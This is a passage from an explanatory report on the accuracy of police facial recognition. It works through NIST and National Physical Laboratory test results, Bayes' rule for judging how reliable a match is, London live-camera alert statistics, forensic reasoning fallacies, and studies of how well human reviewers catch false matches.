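NIST's current example from one-to-many search is more extreme. Its testers searched application photographs, similar to visa pictures, against a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 people. They set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger. For one algorithm, that rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or roughly 40%, and 19 times as high for West African women.

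NIST warns that these figures do not carry over to other galleries, because they depend on how many people from each group the gallery holds. This one held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances of a false match. After adjusting for that, the false match rate per comparison is still about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so the factor of 19 understates the algorithm's difficulty with them. Per comparison, the factor is about 50. In a gallery with equal numbers of each group, the results for East Asian and West African women would be much closer than they are in NIST's table.

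The test is also a limited guide to mixed cities. NIST had no record of ethnicity, so it used country of birth instead and chose regions that were far apart, with little recent migration between continents. False matches were at least ten times more common within a region than between regions. That difference is probably less sharp where more people have mixed ancestry.

Vendors reply that large gaps are a fault of particular products, and the evidence partly supports them. In the same NIST table, another algorithm's FPIR was at most three times as high for any group as for East European women. After the correction for gallery size, the gap between West African and East European women was a factor of about 60 for one algorithm and 4 for another. IDEMIA Public Security says that its 2026 entry, which led the mugshot tests, is also in the top tier for equal false positive rates, but it gives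 no figures. If that is right, a police force can have both accuracy and similar false positive rates across groups, provided it buys the right software and replaces the old.

### The algorithm in the UK police database

The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the program that the Police National Database was using in 2025, version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. Each volunteer posed for pictures in the style of custody photographs, police officers' phone photographs, ordinary camera photographs and selfies.

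The gallery contained about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody photographs of about 116,000 people. It had roughly 30,000 pictures for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White), so no group had more chances of a false match than another. The testers added one custody-style picture of each volunteer for the mated searches and left it out for the non-mated searches. They omitted comparisons between one pair of identical twins.

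With no threshold, the software did almost perfectly when the person was there to find. It ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches and second in two others, and could not process the last picture. For the 3,914 non-mated searches the results depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Hit rate | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
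| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women who were not in the gallery matched a stranger in about one search in ten, against one in 250 (0.4%) for Black men. The gaps between White subjects and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, are far too large to be chance, but their exact size is less certain. The standard error of the White figure is 0.04%, as large as the figure itself, which would be expected if a single volunteer accounted for all the false matches in that group. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio between the Asian and White rates, so describing the Asian rate as a hundred times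 the White one is a poor summary.

The FPIR also varied with age, but in a different pattern from the one NIST found in 2019. At this threshold, it was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. The gallery's age makeup may explain much of this gap, because three-quarters of the people in it were 40 or younger when police photographed them.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but introduced a different inequality, in the hit rate. It was 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects, and only 83.0% for Black men. There was later a dispute over which threshold the police should use.

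In a police search, a false match harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe. The laboratory therefore examined who would appear on the lists. It reweighted the searches to reflect the mix of people police arrest in England and Wales, most of whom are White men. This reduced the share of non-mated searches that returned anyone at a threshold of 0.70 from 34% to 13%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

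Its figures also show the remaining bias. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, and Asian men made up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false matches. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches. These shares come from a gallery with equal numbers from each group. Black women's share of the false matches would be smaller in the real database, which presumably holds far fewer Black women than White men.

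### What zero false matches can hide

Zero false matches in 3,914 searches is consistent with a true FPIR of up to nearly 0.08%, or about one search in 1,300, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If the true FPIR were 0.0765%, the chance of seeing no false matches would be 5%, because 0.999235 raised to the power 3,914 is 0.05.

That limit applies to a gallery of 180,000. The Police National Database is far larger, and a gallery of 19 million would be about 105 times the size of the one tested. If false matches increase with gallery size according to the formula, a rate of 0.08% would become about 8%, the 0.2% measured at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%, and the 2.7% at 0.80 would become about 94%.

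Even the limit of 0.08% is too optimistic, because it treats the 3,914 searches as independent. They came from 401 people, with about ten pictures each, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture will probably do so in others. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports a standard error of 0.5%, about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, which suggests the test was only as precise as about 1,000 independent searches. With zero false matches in 1,000 searches, the limit rises to about 0.3%, which scales to more than 25% in a gallery of 19 million.

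The true rate is probably well below these limits. FPIR fell by a factor of about 13 between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85. If it fell by the same factor again between 0.85 and 0.90, it would be about 0.015% in the test gallery and between 1% and 2% in a gallery of 19 million. This estimate extrapolates from two steps and relies on a formula that may not suit Cognitec's software. It also applies to sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which few shop cameras produce. To show with 95% confidence that the rate at 0.90 is below about 1% in the full database, the testers would need some 30,000 independent searches without a false match, or a test on the full database.

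## How likely is a match to be the right person?

Testers measure hit rates and false positive rates on photographs of people whose identity they know. An investigator with a match knows whom the software returned and wants to know whether that is the person in the picture. To work this out from the testers' figures, she also needs q, the chance before the search that the culprit has a photograph in the gallery.

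### Two ways to get a match

When a system with a threshold returns a match, either the culprit is in the gallery and the software has found him, or he is not and it has returned a stranger. The chance that a match is right is the number of right matches divided by the total number of matches.

Suppose a system runs 1,000 searches with a hit rate of 90% and an FPIR of 5%, and the culprit is in the gallery half the time. The 500 searches for people in the gallery produce 450 right matches and the other 500 produce 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of the matches are right. If the culprit is in the gallery only one time in ten, 100 searches produce 90 right matches and the other 900 produce 45 wrong ones. About 67% of the matches are then right, although the software and its threshold are the same.

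The general formula is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes:

chance that a match is right = q × hit rate / (q × hit rate + (1 − q) × FPIR)

Without a threshold, every search returns a candidate, so the top candidate's accuracy is measured across all searches. If the culprit is in the database in 10% of searches (q = 10%) and the software ranks him first in 90% of those, the top candidate is the right person 9% of the time. Even a perfect algorithm would be right at most 10% of the time, because the culprit is missing from the database in the other 90% of searches.

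| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery (q) | FPIR 0.5% | FPIR 5% | FPIR 50% | No threshold, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 64% | 45% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% | 17% | 9% |
| 1% | 65% | 15% | 2% | 0.9% |

According to NIST, operators usually pick a threshold to reach a chosen FPIR. That determines the column of the table but not the row, so two police forces with the same product and settings can have very different shares of wrong matches if one mostly looks for people with arrest records and the other does not.

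The rule is easier to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance for and nine against, or 10%. A match multiplies the odds by the hit rate divided by the FPIR, which in this example is 90/5 = 18. The odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the 67% from before. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out searches in which the culprit is in the gallery but the software misses him and returns a stranger. These are rare enough that including them lowers the 67% only to about 66%.

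The 95% is the chance that a list with at least one match includes the right person. The chance that any one name is right is lower, because a list can include a stranger as well as the culprit, or two strangers. In the example with q at 50%, the 1,000 searches return the 450 right names and about 51 strangers' names, so a name picked from the lists is right about 90% of the time.

The formula also treats every score above the threshold alike. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police database software, a match would be right about 97% of the time with a threshold of 0.80 and q at 50%. But only 1.6% of the searches for people in the gallery gave the right person a score between 0.80 and 0.85, while 2.5% of the searches for people outside it had their best score in that range. A match in that range would be right only about 39% of the time, and should make an investigator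 who began at 50% less confident that the culprit is in the gallery.

Repeated attempts also make a match less reliable. Suppose an officer tries five different stills, and each has an independent 5% chance of matching a stranger. The chance of at least one false match is 23%. With q at 10%, a match found this way is right about a third of the time, even if five attempts never miss a culprit who is in the gallery. Stills from one camera resemble each other, so their chances are not independent, and the true figure lies between a third and the two-thirds for a single search.

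Even a correct match identifies only the person in the picture, who may not have committed the crime. A camera at a shop door, for example, photographs customers as well as thieves.

### Estimating q

For a gallery of police photographs, q is roughly the chance that the culprit has been through custody in the area the gallery covers. It will be high for a burglar whose methods detectives recognise, and low for a first-time offender or a tourist. It is zero when the face belongs to no real person, as with a synthetic face.

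A police unit can estimate its average q from its own records. The share of searches that return a match, which it can count, must equal q × hit rate + (1 − q) × FPIR. Solving for q gives:

q = (share of searches with a match − FPIR) / (hit rate − FPIR)

If 135 of 1,000 searches return a match, the hit rate is 90% and the FPIR is 5%, then q is 0.085/0.85, or 10%.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed FPIR. If the unit's footage is poor and the true FPIR is 10%, the same 135 matches imply a q of about 4%, and only about 29% of the matches are right instead of 67%. A unit that takes its error rates from a test on good photographs can therefore badly overestimate how many of its matches are right. It could get a better estimate by following up a random sample of its matches until it knows from other evidence who was in each picture. Counting convictions is not a reliable check, because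 a wrongful conviction would be counted as a correct match.

Enlarging the gallery raises both q and the FPIR. Suppose a force adds driving licence photographs that make its gallery ten times as large. At the same threshold, the FPIR rises from 5% to about 40%. If q rises from 50% to 80%, the chance that a match is right falls from 95% to 90%. The force would find more culprits but also accuse more strangers. To avoid the extra false accusations, it would have to raise the threshold and lose some of the hits it had gained.

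### London's live cameras

Live cameras check every passer-by against a watchlist, and almost none of them are on it. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police, using a threshold of 0.6, recorded 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The force scanned more than three million faces, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

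The false alert rate is the ten false alerts divided by the number of people who walked past. The share of alerts that were wrong is the same ten divided by the 2,077 alerts, which is 0.5%, about 1,500 times as high. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second number, which depends on how many wanted people walk past.

In London about one passer-by in 1,450 set off a correct alert. If a tenth as many wanted people had walked past the same cameras, there would have been about 207 correct alerts and still ten false ones, so nearly 5% of alerts would have been wrong. With a hundredth as many, a third would have been wrong, and with none, all of them would have been. The false alert rate would have been 0.0003% in each case.

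Something close to the last case has happened. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. By contrast, the Metropolitan Police ran eight deployments in and around Notting Hill over the bank holiday weekend of 30 and 31 August 2026. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a list of every deployment that year, records about 293,000 faces seen there and 221 alerts, one of them false.

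| Operation | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of faces | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,850 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Notting Hill, 30–31 August 2026 | about 293,000 | 220 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
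| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

We can't tell from the station figures whether few wanted people came through or the cameras missed them. A low hit rate raises the share of wrong alerts, just as a low q does. The trial continued, and by late September it had covered more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

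The 2026 totals in the table are sums of almost 300 deployments, since the Metropolitan Police list gives no totals. The force has also published two figures that partly overlap with those in the table. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave 12 false alerts among more than three million faces for 2025. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, which ended in March 2026, produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by and led to over 170 arrests. The false alert rate has stayed at about one in 300,000 in every large London count, though with only 10 or 17 events in each, a change of a third either way could easily be chance.

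Small trials cannot test a rate this low. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that the Home Office scanned 3,571 faces in three sessions at the Welsh port of Holyhead and got one alert, which was correct. At London's rate, only about one in 80 trials of that size would produce a false alert.

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the guidance for police in England and Wales, links the number of false alerts mainly to the number of people scanned, and less to the size of the watchlist. By the formula for FPIR, both should count equally. But London's watchlist varied much less than its crowds in 2026. It stayed between about 15,000 and 19,000 people, while the crowds ranged from 1,699 to 59,184 faces. The 17 false alerts work out at about one per five billion comparisons.

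### Who decides that an alert was correct

An alert shows an operator a picture of the passer-by and a picture of the person on the watchlist. If the operator decides from the pictures that they show different people, the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* calls this a false alert. If officers stop the passer-by and find that they are not the person on the watchlist, the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls this a confirmed false alert. The London cameras wrongly picked out ten people in 2024–25. Metropolitan Police officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

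An alert can also count as correct without anyone checking the person's identity. About 50 of the 2026 alerts are listed as correct but unconfirmed, presumably because the operator thought the match was right but officers did not stop the person. Another 13 are unclassified because their rows are incomplete. Even if all of these were wrong, 97% of the alerts would still have been right, so the main finding holds despite the loose definition.

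The alerts don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. To measure that, a force puts people it knows on the watchlist, has them walk past the cameras, and counts how often the system recognises them. The Home Office warns users against aiming only for a high score on this test, because that can produce an unmanageable number of false alerts.

Eight of the ten people in the 2024–25 false alerts were black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Metropolitan Police called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. But ten cases can be enough to show a significant imbalance when the split is this uneven. If a quarter of the people scanned were black and everyone had the same risk, eight or more out of ten would be black in about one in 2,400 such samples. The chance reaches 5% only if about half the people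 scanned were black, so the force's conclusion holds only if the cameras were mostly in places with crowds like that.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose a shop camera films a robbery in a city where five million people could have been the robber. Software matches the footage to one resident, and an expert testifies that only one person in a million would match it as closely by chance. The prosecutor tells the jury that the defendant therefore has only a one in a million chance of being innocent.

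The expert gave the chance that an innocent person would match, but the prosecutor treated it as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a city of five million, about five innocent people would score that high, and we can assume the robber would too. With no other evidence, the defendant is one of about six people who fit equally well, so the chance that he is the robber is about 17%. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987.

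They also named the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, which is to argue that a match is worthless because five other people would match as well. But the match raised the chance that the defendant is the robber from one in five million to one in six, and a little other evidence could settle the question.

The calculation gives every innocent resident the same chance of matching. If the defendant has brothers in the city, 17% is too high.

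An officer using live cameras could make the same mistake by assuming that a system with a false alert rate of 0.0003% is 99.9997% likely to be right about the person it flags. In the station trial, the only alert in the first 330,000 faces was false.

### The dispute over DNA databases

Forensic scientists long debated how finding a suspect by searching a database changes the strength of a DNA match. The usual measure of that strength is the random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person has the same DNA profile as the crime scene sample.

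In 1996 the US National Research Council, in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, advised multiplying the probability that a random person would match by the number of people in the database. If that probability is one in a million and the police search 100,000 profiles, the figure given in court becomes one in ten. The argument is that each profile is another chance of a coincidence, so a jury should give a match from the search less weight than a match with one man whom the police already suspected.

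David Balding and Peter Donnelly disagreed in the same year, in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*. They pointed out that the search also excluded the other 99,999 people as possible culprits, which makes the case against the one who matched slightly stronger.

Suppose the culprit is equally likely to be any of a million people, 100,000 of whom are in the database. If police had tested only the defendant, about one other person in the million would be expected to match, so the chance that he is the culprit would be 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If police instead search the database and only he matches, 900,000 people remain untested. About 0.9 of them would be expected to match, so the chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), about 53%.

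The contrast is greatest if the database holds all million people and exactly one matches. He must be the source, barring laboratory errors and identical twins. Yet multiplying one in a million by a million, as the Council's rule requires, gives 1, as though the match were no evidence that he was the source.

The Council's figure of one in ten is approximately the chance that a search of 100,000 innocent people returns a match, which for a face search is the FPIR. The chance that the culprit is in the database, q, is also one in ten here. With a hit rate of 100%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the match is the culprit as 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, the same answer as Balding and Donnelly's. A bigger database raises the chance of a coincidence but also the chance that the culprit is in it. A court that hears only the Council's figure isn't told how likely the culprit is to be in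 the database. The Council's caution does protect defendants when a jury wouldn't otherwise think about coincidence at all.

Much of this also applies to faces. The FPIR already accounts for the size of the gallery, so multiplying it by that size would count the size twice. Without a threshold, the Council's worry applies in full, because a search of a gallery of innocent people will always return one of them.

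Ruling out other people strengthens a face match less than a DNA match. A clear DNA profile that differs from the sample rules a person out, but a low face score may only mean a bad photograph. Suppose a gallery holds all million possible culprits, the software has a false match rate of one in a million, and exactly one person matches. If the hit rate is 90%, the chance that he is the right person is also 90%. If poor footage lowers the hit rate to 50%, that chance falls to 50%, because the software may well have missed the culprit.

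The match probability is also less stable for faces. A DNA laboratory can estimate it from how common each part of the profile is, while the false match rate for a face depends on the software, the picture and the group the person belongs to. A DNA laboratory can also often test more of the genome after a search. An earlier committee of the same Council recommended this in 1992, with only the new results to count as evidence in court. With a blurred image of a face, there is nothing further to test. Running a second program on the same image helps less than it seems to, because a man who resembles the culprit in one program will often resemble him in another.

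### Adding evidence that does not depend on the face

Evidence from another source can help tell the right person from a lookalike when a second look at the same picture cannot. In the earlier search with q at 10%, a match above the threshold has 2 to 1 odds of being right. Suppose phone records place the matched man near the shop at the time of the robbery. If he is the robber, there might be an 80% chance of finding such a record, since some robbers leave their phones at home. If he is a lookalike from elsewhere in the region, the chance might be 1%. The record therefore multiplies the odds by 80 (80% divided by 1%), to 160 to 1, and the chance that he is the right person rises from 67% to 99.4%.

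When a search has no threshold, the same record would raise the chance that the top candidate is the right person from 9% to about 89%. About one such man in nine would still be innocent.

The records can also lower the probability that the man is the robber. If they place his phone across the region, which has a 20% chance of happening if he is the robber and a 99% chance if he is a lookalike, the probability falls from 67% to about 29%. A record that is harder to fake, such as a passport check at a foreign airport an hour before the robbery, would bring it close to zero.

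The strength of the evidence depends on how often it would fit an innocent lookalike. If the matched man lives two streets from the shop, his phone might be nearby at that hour 20% of the time even if he is innocent. The phone record then multiplies the odds by only 4, and the chance that he is the right person rises to 89% instead of 99.4%. An investigator who has already used his address to justify a high q should not count it again.

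Evidence about appearance may add almost nothing when face search found the suspect. Suppose a witness describes a thin man in his twenties with a narrow face, which fits one man in 50 in the city. If police found a suspect through his phone records, fitting that description would multiply the odds that he is the culprit by up to 50. If face search found him, the multiplier is close to 1, because nearly every lookalike the software could have returned is also a thin young man with a narrow face. If the witness then picks him from a line-up, that may add just as little, because the software returned him for looking like the man the witness saw.

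## Can human reviewers catch a false match?

Police forces usually have a person check the candidates before anyone acts on a search. The check helps only if that person can tell the culprit from a stranger the software picked out because they look alike. Most people find this hard, and many professionals do no better than students.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People recognise a friend in a blurred photograph because they have seen how that face varies with angle and lighting. With a stranger they have only the pictures in front of them, so when two pictures differ, they cannot tell whether the cause is the camera, ten years of ageing or a different person.

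Psychologists test face matching with pairs of photographs. The short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test has 40 pairs, half of which show the same person photographed minutes apart with two cameras. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports error rates of up to 20%, even with good, evenly lit pictures. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that the average person's error rate on such tasks is 20% to 30%, compared with 50% for guessing.

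People who check faces for a living are often no better at it than other people. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with the people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On tests with photographs alone, they did no better than students.

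If a reviewer approves 75% of correct matches and 25% of false ones, her approval triples the odds that a match is right. In the earlier search where the culprit had a 10% chance of being in the gallery, her approval raises the probability that a match above the threshold is right from 67% to 86%. For the top candidate from a search without a threshold, the probability rises from 9% to 23%, so more than three-quarters of the candidates she approves are still innocent. These calculations use error rates from ordinary test pairs, and the pairs a search produces are harder to judge.

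### Choosing from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from a real search. The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the researchers had Cognitec software search more than a million passport photographs and return the eight most similar. On half the lists they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or reject all eight faces.

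In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for teenagers and young adults, and 39% for children. The second experiment limited viewing to 18 seconds per list and added passport staff. The 24 officers who routinely review such lists, about 60 a day, were right 48% of the time, the same as 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right 69% of the time.

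Years in the job made no difference in either staff group. The officers had served between two months and 26 years, and individual scores among the staff ranged from 20% to 85%. Experience probably didn't help because officers rarely learn whether they were right, so practice alone doesn't show them their mistakes. The examiners had more training, discussed cases with colleagues and got feedback, but they may also have been better at the task before they started. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

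Other evidence on practice is a little more encouraging. In the talk *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, Fitzgerald (2026), a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, cites a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues that compared 150 novices with 99 professional reviewers. The novices had an error rate of 19%. The rate was 24% for reviewers who did up to ten comparisons a day and 10% for those who did more than 50. Heavy daily practice may make reviewers more accurate, or employers may give the most work to people who are already good at it.

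The examiners in the passport experiment missed the applicant as often as everyone else did. They did better overall because they made fewer false matches, the mistake that harms innocent people.

Reviewing a list is difficult largely because it gives the reviewer several chances to go wrong and its faces are unusually similar. Someone who would accept each of eight wrong faces only 8% of the time would still pick an innocent person from about half of the lists. Errors were common even on lists that did not include the applicant, which White and colleagues attribute to software choosing the candidates from a database far larger than any that earlier experimenters had searched by hand.

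The test differs from real passport work, where perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent and there is seldom a correct match to find. People tend to miss things that are rare. In one experiment on checking photo ID, participants missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only one pair in ten was. So a reviewer who sees only matches above a strict threshold, nearly all of them correct, may struggle to notice the occasional wrong one.

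### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

The best human performance comes from trained forensic examiners and from people with exceptional natural ability, whom psychologists call super-recognisers. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared both with other groups and with four neural networks dating from 2015 to 2017. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of faces, selected for difficulty, of which 12 showed the same person and 8 showed different people. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly different" to "strongly the same". Students did the test in one session, while the other groups had three months and could use their own tools.

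The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The researchers also averaged the ratings of several people from the same group.

| Group | People | Median AUC, one person | Median AUC, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
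| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 (four people) |
| Facial reviewers, with less training | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 (ten people) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 (three people) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 (ten people) |

The four networks scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, so in about two years the software improved from the level of a student to slightly above the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's scores gave a median of 1.00, better than two examiners together. Averaging works when people make mistakes on different pairs, because their errors cancel out.

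Job titles were only a rough guide to ability, since each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student. But examiners rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs, or about four ratings out of 456.

Those four came from only eight pairs of strangers, which the researchers had chosen partly because software from 2006 got them wrong. A search of millions of photographs with current software produces a different set of strangers. Adding a network's score would also help less in a search, because the candidate is on the list for having a high score with that network, and averaging the same score in again would count the likeness twice.

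Examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy in different ways. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 16 examiners and 37 super-recognisers took a professional test of 20 pairs of faces. The examiners had an AUC of 91% and took an average of 8.7 hours, while the super-recognisers had an AUC of 88% and took 1.1 hours. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. They answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognisers. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, that super-recognisers' answers cluster at the confident end of the scale.

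Super-recognisers are quick and seldom miss a face, which suits them to sorting long lists. Seven of them scored 76% on the passport lists, which is not reliably better than the examiners' 69%. A mistaken super-recogniser may sound very sure to a detective or a jury.

Current software matches faces much more accurately than ordinary people do. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) built a test of 160 pairs of men's faces with the ethnic mix of London. In a pilot, 30 people got 64% of the answers right on average. A research neural network got all 160 right.

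An algorithm also beat people at telling twins apart. Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, showed 87 students pairs of cropped faces. When both faces looked at the camera, the students' average AUC was 0.97 for telling pairs of the same person from pairs of unrelated people, and 0.87 for telling them from pairs of identical twins. When one face was in full profile, these figures fell to 0.87 and 0.65. The algorithm matched or beat the best students at nearly every angle.

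This can be consistent with NIST's finding that leading algorithms match almost every pair of identical twins, because AUC measures only whether two photos of the same person score higher than photos of two twins. If a network gave twins a score of about 0.80 and photos of the same person about 0.90, its AUC would be close to 1, but a search with a threshold of 0.60 would still match every pair of twins.

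### Do people and software mistake the same strangers?

Suppose one stranger in 10,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a particular reviewer. A gallery of a million people then holds about 100 who could fool her. If the software's similarity scores were unrelated to how alike the faces look to her, its top candidate would almost never be one of those 100, and she would quickly reject nearly every false match. If the scores matched her perception exactly, the top candidate would almost always be one of them, and she would catch almost no false matches.

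The 2023 comparison of 177 people and 10 networks seems to support the hope that human reviewers can catch false matches. For pairs of different people, the average correlation between human and network ratings was −0.19, so the pairs that people found less alike tended slightly to get higher scores from the networks. But the test had only seven such pairs, and because the people largely agreed with one another, having 177 of them does not make up for so few pairs.

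In two studies with more face pairs, the correlation was positive. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between people's average similarity ratings and the network's scores for 16 pairs of different people, though with so few pairs it could be chance. Parde and colleagues used 40 pairs of unrelated people at each angle and found a correlation of about 0.47 for faces looking at the camera. Both teams averaged the ratings of many people, which strengthens a correlation by removing individual quirks but would not normally turn a negative one positive. The best reading of the three studies is that human and machine mistakes overlap modestly. This fits the passport experiment, in which faces chosen by software fooled people so often.

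Human review is therefore worth having as a second check. A reviewer can reject candidates who look like the culprit only to the software, but those who pass review look like him to both the software and a person, and are the most likely to convince a detective or a witness as well.

### What a score does to the reviewer

A reviewer adds most if she judges the faces without knowing what the software concluded, but most systems show her at least a ranking. To test the effect of such information, Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people online to compare a surveillance picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent, whom a face search had supposedly found. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

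People rated each face for likeness on a scale of 1 to 7. The face with a score of 98 averaged 4.2, the face with a 90 averaged 3.6 and the face with an 84 averaged 3.2. Each candidate still got about a third of the identifications, so the scores did not affect whom people chose. A second task replaced the scores with random facts about each candidate's past. Of the people who chose someone, 51% picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison when the crime happened, and 23% the man with a military record.

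In the first task, 74% of participants picked an innocent candidate, and 57% did so in the second. The police know that the fillers in a line-up are innocent, so they can tell that a witness who picks one is mistaken. But every face on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. Garvie (2023) makes a related comparison between a reviewer with a candidate list and an eyewitness with an array of photographs.

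The participants were untrained, and many were inattentive to the details. The score task used White faces and the background task used Black faces, so the experiment cannot show whether a criminal record sways people more than a number does. It does show that a meaningless number can change how alike two faces look.

The order of a list can have a similar effect on experts. In a 2012 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

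A plain verdict of "same" or "different" also sways people. In three experiments in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, wrong verdicts lowered accuracy. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes research in which made-up verdicts influenced people who had been told to disregard them, and in which verdicts supposedly from another person had a similar effect. A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision is therefore a weaker check than she appears. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found that people relied on the software more when masks hid part of the faces, but were just as confident. Blurred or partly hidden faces in shop footage may well have the same effect.

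However, people often overrule the software, even when it is right. Mueller and colleagues told participants that their network was more than 99.9% accurate on similar faces, and it made no errors on the pairs in the experiment. Participants rated each pair on their own, then again after seeing the network's result. Their accuracy improved, but nobody reached 100%. In related experiments with a system that did make errors, people missed many of those errors and overruled many correct answers. The combined result was usually better than the person alone and worse than the software alone.

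In the same study, one group saw the network's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but the group without scores was more inclined to answer "match". People who saw scores sensibly changed their minds less when the score was near the threshold.

This is a good argument for showing reviewers the score at a passport gate, where a high score against a single photograph is strong evidence. It doesn't carry over to a search of millions, where the top candidate has a high score because the software looked for the highest one. A reviewer who becomes more confident in the match because of that score is counting the selection as evidence.

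### Showing the matched face to a witness

In a line-up, police place a suspect among several fillers. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (2023) calls a line-up fair if only a memory of the culprit could distinguish the suspect from the rest. Plausible fillers draw mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect.

A face search undermines this protection because the wrong man it finds resembles the culprit. Fitzgerald contrasts this with the mistaken fingerprint match that led investigators to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. The match did not depend on what Mayfield looked like, so a witness would have had no special reason to choose him.

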